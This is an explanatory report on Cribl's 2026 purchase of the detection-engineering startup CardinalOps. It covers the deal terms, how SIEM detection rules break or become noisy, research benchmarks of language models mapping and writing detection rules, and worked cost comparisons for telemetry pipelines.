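# Cribl's Acquisition of the AI Threat Detection Startup CardinalOps

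## The purchase, the two companies and the basic terms

On 14 July 2026 Cribl, a San Francisco software company, announced that it was buying CardinalOps, a small Israeli startup. Cribl's software collects the records computers produce about their activity and sends them to other systems. CardinalOps's software uses AI to check the rules companies use to detect attacks in those records. Cribl (2026) called the startup's product "Agentic Detection Engineering" in its press release. Vendors use "agentic" to describe AI that carries out a series of steps itself rather than only answering questions. Detection engineering is the work of writing, testing, repairing and retiring detection rules.

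Cribl presented the purchase as a path towards replacing the security monitoring systems that its customers had been sending their data to. TechTarget's *Cribl buys CardinalOps for detection engineering, edges into SecOps* described the deal as Cribl's first step beyond routing and managing data.

### How a login becomes an alert

Telemetry is the data that computers, networks and applications record about their own activity. It includes logs, metrics (regular measurements such as processor load), traces (the path of one request through several programs) and other event records. For example, when someone tries to guess the password to an account, the server writes a line to its log for every attempt, recording the time, the account name, the network address the attempt came from, and whether it succeeded.

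Nobody reads the lines as they come in, because people mistype passwords all day and the volumes are very large. Accenture Federal Services, a Cribl customer that does technology work for the US government, handles around five terabytes a day from 90 sites, according to *Cribl*, Raghuram's (2025) company profile for Contrary Research. So the lines first pass through a telemetry pipeline, software that collects telemetry, filters or reshapes it, and sends it to the systems that store or analyse it. The pipeline might strip out unused fields, add the network address's country, and send one copy of the line to cheap storage and another to the SIEM.

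A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers security data from across an organisation, runs detection rules over it and raises alerts. A detection rule is a stored query or condition. In this case, the rule might raise an alert when a single account has more than twenty failed logins within ten minutes and then a successful one. The accountant's account meets that condition, so an alert goes to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. An analyst there checks which country the login came from, calls the accountant and locks the account.

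Whoever wrote the rule probably also labelled it with an entry from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers have been seen using. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the catalogue and lists each method as a technique, such as "Brute Force" for guessing passwords in bulk. Security teams can use these labels to calculate coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques for which an organisation has at least one detection rule. Both Cribl and CardinalOps rely heavily on this figure.

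Cribl's original business sits between the server and the SIEM in this chain. CardinalOps works on the next step, the rule. The two depend on each other because a rule can match only on fields that reach the SIEM.

### Cribl

Clint Sharp, Dritan Bitincka and Ledion Bitincka founded Cribl in 2018. All three came from Splunk, one of the largest sellers of software for searching logs and a leading SIEM vendor. Sharp had led product management for Splunk's cloud service, and the other two had been senior architects. According to Raghuram, they spent 18 months and a good deal of their own money on other ideas before settling on the pipeline.

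They then sold, in effect, a way to pay Splunk less. Splunk charged by the volume of data it took in, so customers got a smaller bill if they filtered out worthless records before sending it the rest. The same method works with other destinations. Sally Beauty, an American retailer, used Cribl to control the records flowing into a rival analytics service from its endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches laptops and servers for signs of attack. This cut the daily volume by 41 per cent. Cribl also charges by volume, though Sharp told TechTarget that it aims to give customers twice the data for the same money.

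The pipeline product is now called Cribl Stream. The company has also added Edge, which collects telemetry on the machines that produce it; Lake, which stores it; and Search, which does federated search, querying data where it is stored instead of first copying it all into a central system. Before July 2026, Cribl could collect, move, store and search security data, but it had much less to offer customers who wanted to know what to look for in that data.

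Cribl's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions in force, reached $100 million in October 2023 and had passed $200 million by January 2025, according to Cribl (2025). It passed $300 million during 2025, according to CRN's *Cribl Acquires CardinalOps In Move To Expand Into Security Operations*. Growth rates based on these figures are rough because they are thresholds the company chose to announce, but they suggest growth of about 50 per cent in 2025, compared with the "more than 70 percent" that Cribl gave for the year before. Growth was slowing in percentage terms, as it usually does at companies of that size, although Cribl was adding revenue in dollars at least as fast as before. Adding a second line of business is one common response to slowing percentage growth.

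Cribl's last known funding round, in August 2024, was a Series E (a fifth major round of venture funding) of $319 million led by GV, Google's venture capital arm. It valued the company at $3.5 billion, 40 per cent more than in 2022 (Cribl, 2024). Only part of the $319 million went to Cribl, because the round included sales by existing shareholders as well as newly issued shares.

Two financial data services that track Cribl list no later funding round, but both put its value well below $3.5 billion by November 2026. Stock Analysis' *Cribl Stock* (2026) shows an implied valuation of $2.44 billion, with the share price at its lowest in a year. DefiLlama (2026) estimates $2.84 billion for the following day. Neither estimate should carry much weight, because they differ by $400 million only a day apart and neither is a price at which Cribl raised money, although both indicate a decline. Sharp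 has said that Cribl will eventually go public, and in January 2025 thought this was at least two years away.

Splunk responded to the loss of data volume by suing Cribl in October 2022. TechTarget's *Splunk-Cribl lawsuit yields mixed result for both companies* reports that in April 2024 a California jury found that Cribl had infringed Splunk's copyright and broken its licence terms, but awarded Splunk $1 of the $155 million it wanted. It also reports that the judge ruled Cribl's reverse engineering of Splunk's data protocol was fair use, a lawful exception to copyright.

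The fair use ruling matters more to Cribl's business than the $1 award. The protocol carries data from Splunk's collectors on customers' machines to Splunk's storage, and the jury found that Cribl had no viable way to work with those systems except by reverse engineering it. According to Sharp, the infringement concerned copies of Splunk's software in Cribl's online marketing demonstrations. Splunk has appealed, and the questions listed in Fed Circuit Blog's *Splunk Inc. v. Cribl, Inc* include whether Cribl may keep running Splunk's software to test and troubleshoot its own, and whether the lower court should revise a permanent injunction. The blog lists no decision yet. A ruling for Splunk on testing could make it harder for Cribl to keep its pipeline compatible with Splunk, which many of its customers would be migrating from if Cribl's plan worked.

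### CardinalOps

Michael Mumcuoglu and Yair Manor founded CardinalOps in early 2020. Both are veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, and both had sold companies before. Mumcuoglu founded LightCyber, which the security company Palo Alto Networks bought. Manor co-founded Netonomy, which was bought by Allot, an Israeli network company, according to Calcalist's *CardinalOps secures $17.5 million Series A to map cyber threats*. Cribl's release of July 2026 instead names Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft as the buyers of the founders' earlier companies. Both accounts could be true if one of the founders had another company that Microsoft bought. CardinalOps (2022) has a longer list of buyers that also includes HP and IBM, but it doesn't state which company each one bought.

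The product went on sale in early 2021. It connects to a customer's existing SIEM from Splunk, Microsoft, IBM or another vendor and recommends new or repaired detection rules in that system's query language. Early customers, which CardinalOps did not name, included a Fortune 50 consumer goods company, a top-ten American law firm and a top-ten cable operator. In March 2022 CardinalOps raised $17.5 million in its first major venture round, a Series A led by Viola Ventures, which brought its total funding to $24 million.

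CardinalOps had raised about $40 million by the time of the sale, roughly $16 million of it in the four years after the Series A. Its investors included Battery Ventures, Gefen Capital, Glilot Capital, In Venture, Symbol, Viola Ventures and XT Hi-Tech, according to Calcalist's *Cribl acquires Israeli cyber startup CardinalOps for around $100 million*. The company had 22 employees in March 2022 and about 25 in July 2026, though it may have grown and shrunk again in between. It raised another $16 million and ended up with only about three more employees, so it probably either did not find a large market on its own or chose not to pursue one. Revenue figures would settle the question, but neither company disclosed CardinalOps's revenue when they announced the deal.

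### What is known about the terms

The price is the least certain detail. Cribl's release gave none, CRN reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms, and SiliconANGLE's *Cribl buys AI-native threat detection engineering startup CardinalOps* (2026) refers to "an undisclosed price". The figure of about $100 million comes from Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, which presented it as an unattributed estimate. Israeli business reporters often hear such numbers from people close to a sale, so it is a reasonable working figure, though no independent source has confirmed it. Glilot Capital, which as an investor would know the true price, repeats Calcalist's headline in the URL of its page on the deal, but the page's text gives no number.

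If the estimate is right, Cribl paid about 2.5 times what investors had put into CardinalOps, and about $4 million per employee. If the price was $70 million, those figures fall to 1.75 times and $2.8 million. The 2.5 multiple is not the investors' return, because founders and staff normally own part of a startup and take part of the proceeds, and later investors usually paid more for their shares. The sale looks respectable but well short of spectacular.

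The sum would be modest for Cribl, at about a third of its annual recurring revenue and about 3 per cent of its 2024 valuation. It is also unclear how Cribl paid. Private companies often buy startups partly with their own shares, and if Cribl did so here, the dollar figure would depend on whether those shares were valued at the 2024 round's price or at the lower estimates of 2026.

Calcalist reports that CardinalOps has about 25 employees, most of them in Israel, and that they will join Cribl. TechTarget, which interviewed Sharp that week, reports "some 20 security engineers". The two figures are consistent if the other employees work in areas such as sales and finance, though neither outlet gives a breakdown. Sharp said Cribl needed to bring in security expertise as its customers asked it for more. By that account, Cribl was buying a team as well as a product, which makes price per employee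 a more reasonable measure here than for most acquisitions.

Cribl also said it would open an office in Tel Aviv. CardinalOps already had offices in Tel Aviv and Boston, so the new office would start with most of its staff in place. Calcalist expects Cribl to expand its operations in Israel from there.

The remaining gap is the closing date, when ownership legally changed hands. Cribl titled its 14 July release "Cribl Acquires CardinalOps" but wrote in the text that it "is acquiring" the company. Sharp used the same words that day in Cribl's *A New Way to SIEM* (2026). Companies usually use this wording when they have signed a deal but not yet completed it. On 15 July, Cribl's head of product marketing wrote in *What the CardinalOps acquisition means for you* (2026) that integration work was "already underway". The law firm Paul Hastings (2026) announced the same day that it had advised Cribl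 on "its acquisition" and mentioned no outstanding conditions.

On 19 August, Cribl (2026) announced that it had bought technology from Radiant Security, a startup whose software investigates security alerts. It called this its second security acquisition of the year, "following its acquisition of CardinalOps in July". (A third purchase, of a company named Tero, came later in the year.) Taken literally, this wording means the CardinalOps deal closed between 14 and 31 July. A deal between two private companies, one of them with 25 employees, could easily close that fast, or on the day of signing. But neither Cribl nor its lawyers gave a closing date in any of these announcements.

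## How CardinalOps finds missing, broken and noisy detection rules

Cribl (2026) described CardinalOps's software as a layer on top of a customer's existing SIEM and EDR tools, rather than a replacement for a SIEM.

### From reading the rules to changing them

CardinalOps described the workflow in a joint presentation with SANS (2023), a security training organisation whose survey of detection engineers it had sponsored. The software logs in to the SIEM much as a human user would, but through the application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send the SIEM queries and commands. It reads the rules and their metadata and maps each rule to ATT&CK techniques. The customer adds its own priorities, such as particular hacking groups. The software then issues recommendations, which CardinalOps calls "cards". Once the customer has acted on a card, the software writes the change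 directly into the SIEM.

The new rules CardinalOps recommends come from a curated database, which seems to have held more than 6,000 entries in 2023. The company adapts the rules before offering them, and in the software marketplace of CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, it advertises them as "auto-customized for your environment". For instance, a generic rule about failed logins might refer to a field named `user` where the customer's SIEM uses `account_name`, and the rule cannot work until the field name is changed.

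CardinalOps' datasheet *Detection Posture Management* (2024) also lists CrowdStrike and another SIEM, Google Chronicle, among the supported systems. The EDR connections matter because EDR products have their own detection rules. A technique with no rule in the SIEM may have one in the EDR product, so a count based on the SIEM alone could report a gap that doesn't exist. Giving CardinalOps this access also requires some trust, because an account that can repair detection rules can also turn them off.

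### How a rule breaks silently

Take a rule for catching encoded PowerShell commands. PowerShell is a scripting tool that comes with Windows, and it accepts commands in an encoded form that looks like a random string of letters and digits. Attackers use the encoding to disguise what a command does. When such a command runs, the computer can record it in a log, and a parser (software that splits raw log lines into named fields) puts the command's text in a field called `command_line`. Every five minutes the SIEM runs the rule, which in simplified form is:

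`process_name = "powershell.exe" AND command_line CONTAINS "-EncodedCommand"`

Then someone installs a parser update that puts the same text in a field called `process_command_line`. The logs still arrive and the rule hasn't changed, but new events no longer have a `command_line` field, so the condition is never true. The query runs on schedule, finishes without an error and returns no results, as it does on any day without an attack. If an attacker runs an encoded command that afternoon, the SIEM will store the evidence in `process_command_line`, which the rule doesn't check.

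A practitioner writing for SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software, describes exercises in which rules failed to fire on the techniques they were written to detect. The rules had passed review and had once worked. Sometimes a field name or log format had changed. Sometimes a colleague had tuned the rule to cut false alarms and accidentally excluded the real attack. Analysts don't complain about missing alerts the way they complain about false alarms. SCYTHE has a commercial interest in making this point because its product finds such failures, but the failures are simple enough for any SIEM user to reproduce.

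Cribl lists several other causes. Somebody may change a filter to save money, so that certain events no longer reach the SIEM, while the rule that needs them keeps running. Another cause is a mismatch with a data model, a shared naming scheme that lets one rule cover logs from several products. If Linux logins drop out of the scheme, a rule for suspicious logins will still fire on Windows, which makes the fault harder to notice. A speaker on Blueprint, a cyber defence podcast, points out that an attacker can also break a rule deliberately by disabling a log source. Detection rules need events to match, so missing data does not trigger them.

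Some SIEMs report some of these faults. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot detection rules* lists an error for rules that refer to a field that did not exist during the period searched. This error would not necessarily catch a parser that has stopped filling a field, because the field remains in the SIEM's list of fields even if it is empty in every event.

A program can find the broken PowerShell rule without AI by listing the fields and log sources the rule needs, then counting how many recent events contain them. If `command_line` appeared in 200,000 events a day last week and in none today, the rule is broken. In the CrowdStrike listing, CardinalOps describes a similar check, which continuously tests whether each rule has the "required prerequisites to execute". A capable team could build some of this itself. NVISO, a European security firm, found in *Detection Engineering* (2025) that SIEMs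 and EDRs offer few or no tools for monitoring live rules, and turned to its own automation.

Rules that depend on rare events are harder to check. A field that appears only when someone erases a security log might be absent for months on a healthy network, and a simple count would flag the rule that relies on it as broken. Telling a broken rule from a rare event takes a longer history, a test event, or knowledge of what that log source normally produces. A vendor that has seen the same source at many customers probably has an advantage over a team working alone.

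### What a broken rule does to coverage

Suppose an organisation wants to detect ten ATT&CK techniques. The numbers here are invented.

| Techniques | Are the logs good enough? | Is there a rule? | Does the rule work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Yes | No | – |
| 9 and 10 | No | No | – |

Four of the ten techniques have a rule, so nominal coverage is 40 per cent. The only rule for technique 4 is the PowerShell rule broken by the renamed field, so working coverage is 30 per cent. The logs would support rules for eight techniques, or 80 per cent.

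The easiest improvement is to correct one field name, which restores working coverage to 40 per cent. Writing rules for techniques 5 to 8 would then double coverage without any new data. New rules will not help with techniques 9 and 10 until the organisation collects better logs, and Cribl sees a link between that work and its pipeline.

A broken rule lowers working coverage only if the technique has no other working rule. With a second, healthy rule for technique 4, the figure would have stayed at 40 per cent. CardinalOps estimates that 13 per cent of SIEM rules can never fire, which BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) attributes to faults such as misconfigured data sources and missing log fields. The resulting loss of coverage could be much smaller than 13 per cent, or larger if the broken rules happen to be the only ones for their techniques.

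### Noisy rules

The PowerShell rule could also fail in the opposite way, by flagging legitimate activity. Administrators use encoded commands too, and a tool that installs software might run one on every machine each night. If the rule raises 500 alerts in a month and 460 come from that tool's account, analysts soon start closing the alerts unread. According to CrowdStrike's *Why the Detection Funnel Hits Diminishing Returns*, the team then tends to run out of time to check every alert and turn the rule off. When it later investigates a real break-in, it finds that many of the rules it had ignored were right.

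CardinalOps tries to narrow such rules instead. According to CyberSecTools' *CardinalOps Threat-Informed Detection Engineering*, a product directory entry, the software uses statistics and "AI-assisted pattern recognition" to recommend which logs a rule should exclude. For the PowerShell rule, counting alerts by account would be enough. One account produces 92 per cent of them, so the obvious suggestion is an exception for that account when it runs that tool.

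In May 2026 CardinalOps was also advertising a "fleet" of AI agents that use the outcomes of real alerts to reduce false positives and that remove redundant rules, according to Infosec Conferences' *Detection Engineering for the AI Era* (2026), a listing for a CardinalOps webinar. Learning from outcomes makes sense if the outcomes are accurate. If analysts have been closing alerts unread, their records will contain many "false alarm" verdicts, some of them wrong.

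Every exclusion also creates a small blind spot. An attacker who took over the installation tool's account could run encoded commands without triggering the rule, which is the kind of tuning accident SCYTHE described. An exclusion limited to one account, one program and one server is safer than an exclusion for the account alone, and someone who knows the network should review the exclusion before it goes live.

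### Where AI comes in, and who approves the changes

CardinalOps's 2023 presentation already included ATT&CK mapping, repairs to broken and noisy rules, and recommendations for new ones. The basic product therefore did not depend on the "Cardinal AI" suite, which the company launched in July 2025. Language models are most useful for working out what a rule is for and for turning a written threat report into a new rule. Both tasks require some understanding of the attacker's goal, which is rarely explicit in a query.

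In its announcement of the suite, CardinalOps (2025) listed "LLMs for MITRE mapping and detection engineering". LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The suite also included a chat interface called Wingman and a function that connects attackers' known methods to existing rules and recommends new rules. The CrowdStrike listing describes the mapping as "ML-based analytics and feature extraction", which could mean many kinds of machine learning.

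CardinalOps did not name a model in the announcement, give an accuracy figure or say whether customers' rules go to an outside AI company. A buyer could reasonably ask about the last point, because a full set of detection rules shows an attacker what the organisation cannot detect.

CardinalOps promised a "human-in-the-loop decision model for final implementation" for Wingman, which it presented mainly as a way of choosing defences against newly found software flaws. The CrowdStrike listing more clearly covers detection rules, offering customers repair steps that they "can review, test and deploy". Customers may not act on every issue. In one example from the 2023 presentation, the software had identified 179 issues and the customer had fixed 125 rules.

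Cribl's July 2026 brief goes further, describing workflows that "autonomously find and fix" broken and noisy rules. The brief doesn't mention approval, so "fix" could mean changing the live rule or preparing a change for someone to accept. The second reading fits CardinalOps's earlier descriptions better, but customers should confirm this before giving the software write access to their SIEM.

### How well language models map rules to ATT&CK

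Mapping is tedious, and most teams did it by hand in 2023. In the SANS survey, 97.5 per cent of respondents described the process as manual, although a CardinalOps slide in the same presentation gives 78 per cent.

Wudali, Kravchik and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)*, tested whether language models could take over the job of matching rules to ATT&CK techniques. They used 360 of Splunk's published rules for detecting attacks on laptops and servers, and treated Splunk's own ATT&CK labels as the right answers. When they gave GPT-4-Turbo a rule and simply asked for the techniques, it found an average of 46% of the techniques Splunk had listed (recall), and an average of 31% of the techniques it proposed were on Splunk's list (precision).

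The researchers got better results by splitting the task into steps. Their system picks out the program names, file names and similar details in a rule, searches the web for information about them, and writes a plain-language description of the rule. It then identifies the kind of log involved, proposes candidate techniques and discards those with low confidence scores. With the same model, recall rose to 0.75 and precision to 0.52. Most of the improvement in recall came from the web search. With a description but no search, recall was only 0.54. For example, one rule matches soaphound.exe. The name gives little indication of what the program does, but a web search shows that it lists the accounts and machines on a Windows network.

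Some of the apparent errors were faults in the labels. Splunk had labelled a rule for repeated account lockouts "Valid Accounts" but not "Brute Force", which also fits, so a model that proposed both would have scored lower. However, the web search may have inflated the system's score. Splunk publishes its rules with their labels, so a search for an unusual program name could find the answer. The researchers used only rules that Splunk had created or modified after the models' training data ended, but the system could still have found those labels online.

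GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on a related task. The Microsoft researchers had AI agents write detection rules from threat reports, and separately scored how well each agent identified the techniques involved. The score is the number of techniques in both the agent's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either list. Average scores for the 16 model configurations ranged from 0.21 for GPT-5-Mini to 0.62 for a version of GPT-5.1, so even the best one's answers still needed checking.

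Mistakes in mapping rules to techniques distort the coverage figure. In the ten-technique example, if the software wrongly adds technique 5 to the label of a working rule, nominal coverage rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Technique 5 also disappears from the list of gaps, though the organisation still cannot detect it.

### How well language models write rules

A detection rule can be valid and still match the wrong thing. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) gives the example of a rule about curl, a common file-transfer program. The correct rule requires that curl is running and that its command contains a particular prefix for reading local files. One model produced a valid rule that checked only for the prefix, so the rule would have fired on any other program that used that prefix.

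Davaslioglu and Kompella trained a small open model on rules written in Sigma, a vendor-neutral format that software can translate into each SIEM's own query language. On 188 tasks kept out of the training data, it scored 8.17 out of 10, compared with 4.61 for the same model without the extra training and 7.88 for the best general-purpose model they tried. The test was fairly lenient, because the prompts already contained field names and sample values from the correct rule, and a language model graded the answers without running anything on real logs. The grader was gpt-oss:20b, the same general-purpose model that scored 7.88, so any bias towards its own answers was too small to put it first.

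Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RulePilot*, present a system that uses GPT-4o to draft a detection rule in stages, then tests it in Splunk and revises it. They simulated 61 attacks on a Windows machine, loaded the resulting 229,968 log records into Splunk and measured what each rule caught. For several phases of an attack, including the initial break-in, the rules found every malicious record and raised no false alarms. For credential theft, they raised no false alarms but found only 45 per cent of the malicious records. For privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains higher access rights, they found 21 per cent, while GPT-4o alone found none. The failures often came from descriptions that implied the behaviour to look for without stating it.

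Wang and colleagues also found that models have trouble getting field names right, and concluded that a person must check the result. A new rule with a wrong field name is broken from its first day and fails silently, like the PowerShell rule. The ordinary check for missing fields would catch this error, so it is useful for AI-written rules as well as old ones. Each draft cost about six cents and took 78 seconds, which suggests that human review will cost more than drafting.

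The system was better at translation, which matters to a vendor that supports several SIEMs. It converted 30 rules from Microsoft's query language into Splunk's. The 20 simpler rules returned exactly the right records, and the ten that combined several log sources found 91 per cent of the records they should have.

Chakraborty and colleagues set a harder task, because their agents had to start from a published threat report, choose among 12 log sources, test queries and submit a finished rule. The 50 tasks used records of attacks that the researchers staged on Linux machines, container clusters and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.637 out of 1. About a third of the marks were for intermediate steps, and it earned roughly 57 per cent of the marks for finished rules. The average across all models was 0.585 on the Linux tasks and 0.282 on the cloud tasks, where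 a rule often has to connect events from several logs. All the cloud tasks were in the hardest category, so the gap isn't purely due to the platform.

When the researchers gave GPT-5-Mini expert notes on the workflow, query tips and rule templates, it closed a third of its gap to the full GPT-5. CardinalOps's curated database might improve its own models similarly.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence* describes the closest thing to a field trial, a government pilot that was under way in July 2026 and used two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos. Opus wrote detection rules from published research on software flaws, and Mythos staged attacks in a laboratory network and tried to get past them. Opus then revised the rules, and the system tested them on real operational data to reduce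 false alarms. In one case, the original rule caught two of five variants of an attack and the revised rule caught all five. That test favors the revised rule, because the same variants had guided the revision.

The pilot produced eight rules for production use. It took under an hour to do work that normally takes several hours to a week, though analysts still reviewed the rules before adding them to the Centre's collection. In the CrowdStrike listing, CardinalOps calls its own new rules "pre-validated". That could mean anything from checking that the right fields exist to staging an attack like the ones used in Canada, so buyers may want to ask which.

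## Cribl's case for joining data handling and detection

Clint Sharp, Cribl's chief executive, wrote on the company's blog on the day of the announcement that vendors have spent years telling security teams to "send in more data, buy more tools, tune more rules". He said many teams that followed this advice got higher bills and more complicated systems, but still cannot say which attacks they would catch, which of their rules are broken, or whether they are getting better at detection or just producing more alerts. Michael Mumcuoglu, CardinalOps's chief executive, said in Cribl's press release that many teams have plenty of data, tools and alerts but "no real confidence that they are actually protected".

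Cribl puts much of the blame on pricing. If a SIEM vendor charges by volume, every new log source becomes a budget decision. Cribl argues that only a fraction of a company's telemetry reaches the SIEM, and that the licence often determines which data gets there more than investigators' needs do. Detection engineers then work with whatever arrives. Alexandra Gates, Cribl's head of product marketing, wrote on the company's blog that companies have treated data handling and detection engineering as separate projects "on separate clocks". The data team can drop a field to save money without knowing that a detection rule needs it, and detection engineers can ask for more logs without knowing the cost.

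A vendor that controls the pipeline and can read the rules could catch both mistakes. This is the strongest argument for the purchase, and it would hold even if Cribl never built a full SIEM. Sean Sosnowski, a research director at Software Analyst Cyber Research, told TechTarget that security teams now ask whether their data architecture improves coverage, as well as how to move data efficiently.

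### The feedback loop

In the earlier ten-technique example, the organisation had no usable logs for techniques 9 and 10. Suppose technique 9 is smuggling out stolen files inside DNS queries, the requests computers make to look up a website's network address. CardinalOps's software finds no rule for this technique, and the rule it would recommend needs DNS logs that the SIEM doesn't receive. An engineer then sets Cribl's pipeline to collect those logs, perhaps keeping only the fields the rule uses, and switches the rule on.

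Owning the pipeline also helps with repairs. When a parser update renamed the `command_line` field, it broke the PowerShell rule and any other rule that reads that field. A detection engineer with access only to the SIEM might have to edit each of those rules, but one with access to the pipeline can fix them all by changing the name back before the events reach the SIEM. Cribl and CardinalOps mention this use in their joint brief, saying that missing fields and parsing errors can guide changes to the pipeline.

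Software that tracked which rules use a field could also warn an engineer who was about to filter that field out of the pipeline. In August, Cribl (2026) said that its new detection features would identify broken rules "before they fail silently", which seems to require a check of this kind.

The rules also show which data the SIEM doesn't need. If no rule uses a firewall's records of ordinary permitted connections, the pipeline can send them to cheaper storage.

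The two directions can conflict. In the ten-technique example, the organisation had good logs for techniques 5 to 8 but had not written the rules. Software that looked only for unused data might recommend moving those logs out of the SIEM, when it would be better to write the four missing rules. A customer should therefore decide which techniques it wants to detect before it decides which logs it can spare.

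Cribl was already part of a similar loop through a partnership with Exabeam, a SIEM vendor, which it expanded in September 2025. Exabeam's tools identify the data sources that contribute most to security, and Cribl sends data from those sources to Exabeam's SIEM, according to IT Digest. Lower-value data goes to cheaper storage, where it stays searchable, according to the companies' Business Wire release. Common ownership therefore isn't essential, but it probably makes the loop more widely useful, because CardinalOps reads rules from several vendors' SIEMs and EDR products, while Exabeam's tools serve Exabeam's customers. It also means Cribl doesn't have to rely on SIEM vendors that it now wants to compete with.

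The only customer quoted in Cribl's July release was Javier García Quintela, head of information security at the Spanish energy company Repsol. He called CardinalOps and Cribl "a strong combination" and said that improving coverage while controlling cost was critical to justifying security spending to the board. Cribl chose this testimonial for its own announcement, and it includes no figures for coverage or savings. Still, it suggests that at least one large company saw value in pairing the two products before the acquisition.

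### Data that no rule uses

Analysts often need logs that no detection rule reads. When the PowerShell rule fires, an analyst will want to know how the intruder got in, and the answer may be in three-month-old remote-access records that never triggered an alert. The team may also need to know which other machines contacted the attacker's server.

A Cribl co-founder writes in Cribl's *How I think about detection in the pipeline* that a rule can spot something in a single event, but turning it into an alert worth acting on usually means correlating it with other events. Cribl also acknowledges in its August release that investigators need the full history, as do threat hunters, who look for intruders without waiting for an alert.

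Deleting data because no rule uses it is therefore much riskier than moving it. Moving it can still cause trouble if analysts have to file a request and wait for someone to restore an archive. Cribl says this is a common problem with logs that are six or twelve months old.

### Changing systems gradually

Cribl's answer is federated search. In a service description for British public bodies, Cribl (2026) says customers can query several data stores at once, including Cribl Lake, other companies' data lakes and ordinary cloud storage. An analyst could use one query to search all of them for a suspicious network address.

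This is also how Cribl expects customers to move away from a SIEM gradually. A company might first move only its bulky firewall logs, leaving its SIEM and rules in place. If analysts can still find what they need, it can move another source, then buy a smaller SIEM licence at the next renewal. It can also stop there. Gates wrote that customers could keep their existing tools and modernise "on their own timeline instead of a vendor's".

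That is an advantage over a conventional migration, in which a company may have to translate hundreds of rules and run two complete systems side by side before switching one off. But an ordinary SIEM rule can't match events that no longer reach the SIEM. Before moving a source, the customer has to establish that no important rule needs it, or find somewhere else to run the rules that do. CardinalOps can help identify those rules, but whether they can run in Cribl depends on how many of a SIEM's functions Cribl can provide.

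### When diversion saves money

To check the cost claim with invented prices, suppose a company produces 10 terabytes (TB) of telemetry a day. Its SIEM costs 100 units per TB, Cribl costs 20 units per TB entering the pipeline, and cheap storage costs 10 units per TB.

| Daily arrangement | SIEM | Cribl | Cheap storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Cribl, all 10 TB to the SIEM | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
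| Cribl, 1 TB diverted | 900 | 200 | 10 | 1,110 |
| Cribl, 4 TB diverted | 600 | 200 | 40 | 840 |

Cribl's fee applies to all 10 TB, which adds 200 units to the customer's bill. Each TB diverted from the SIEM to cheap storage saves 90 units, the difference in cost between the two. The customer therefore breaks even by diverting about 2.2 TB a day (200 divided by 90). Diverting 4 TB cuts the bill by 16 per cent, while diverting 1 TB raises it by 11 per cent.

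The result depends heavily on the SIEM's price. If the SIEM cost 50 units per TB, the original bill would be 500 and the company would have to divert half its data to break even. Cribl's pipeline is worth most to customers with expensive SIEMs, and a SIEM vendor could weaken the case for it by cutting prices.

Closing gaps in coverage also costs money. If the company diverts 4 TB but then collects 1 TB of new logs for the SIEM, its total cost rises by 120 units, from 840 to 960. It may well be better protected for slightly less than it paid before diverting any data, but it loses most of the saving.

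The calculation leaves out CardinalOps's fee and the staff time needed to run the pipeline. It also holds only if the SIEM bill falls as soon as the data volume does. A company that has bought a year's licence for 10 TB a day may save nothing until it renews.

### Cribl's published prices

Cribl's *Pricing* (2026), a price list for British public bodies, lists the cloud version of Stream at $0.32 per gigabyte (GB), plus a charge for computing infrastructure. The rate falls to $0.26 for "hybrid" processing. Edge costs $0.21 per GB, and Cribl charges for ingest only once when data passes from Edge to Stream.

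At those rates, sending 10 TB a day through Stream would cost $3,200 a day for the data and, if it arrived at a steady pace, about $370 a day for infrastructure in Amazon's London data centres. Together, that is roughly $1.3 million a year. Large customers probably negotiate discounts, but a reviewer on the software review site PeerSpot put enterprise pricing at around 30 cents per GB, close to the list price, and called it "very inexpensive".

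Amazon's cloud division also sells Cribl's software through its online marketplace. The listing, AWS's *Cribl.Cloud Suite*, gives a price of $142,800 for a year at 1 TB a day, or about 39 cents per GB.

SIEM prices are harder to establish. The analyst report *From Pipeline to Platform* (2025) puts the cost of a Splunk licence for 600 GB a day at more than $1 million a year, or at least $4.57 per GB. At that rate, even Cribl's marketplace price is less than a tenth of Splunk's, compared with a fifth in the invented example.

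Storage adds little to the cost. Cribl Lake costs $0.05 per compressed GB for 30 days. According to the analyst report, compression shrinks the data by 80 to 85 per cent, so keeping a TB of original logs for a year would cost between $90 and $120. At these prices, a customer would break even after diverting only about 9 per cent of its data.

That estimate favours Cribl. The Splunk figure is rough and comes from a report that is positive about Cribl, and a company handling 10 TB a day would expect to pay a lower rate per GB than one handling 600 GB. If the SIEM cost a quarter as much, about $1.14 per GB, the break-even point would rise to about 38 per cent.

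Search can be priced by computing time, at $1 per hour of processor time. This suits occasional investigations, but the cost of running detection rules this way could vary widely. A rule that runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day, costs about $29 a year if each run takes one second of processor time and about $1,750 if each takes a minute. A company with 300 rules would want to test them on its own data first, or choose one of Cribl's flat-rate plans.

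Customers also have to predict their use, because Cribl sells cloud services through prepaid credits worth a dollar each. Customers who renew for at least the same amount can carry over 20 per cent. Any other unused credits expire, so a customer that buys too many pays more per GB than the list price.

### What customers report saving

A senior security engineer at a large university told PeerSpot that Cribl had cut the data entering the university's SIEM by "just shy of 40%". That would save a lot of money at the Splunk price above, but almost none if the SIEM cost a quarter as much. Another reviewer reported saving almost 40% of "total cost" but did not make clear whether that included Cribl's fee.

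*From Pipeline to Platform* gives larger figures, with customers reporting that they cut the data they sent to Splunk by more than half. A German multinational said it reduced 5 to 7 TB a day to 500 to 600 GB and that, by its own analysis, it could save millions in licence fees. Reductions of 90 per cent are plausible when logs are full of repeated lines and unused fields, but a company whose logs contain few of these has much less to remove.

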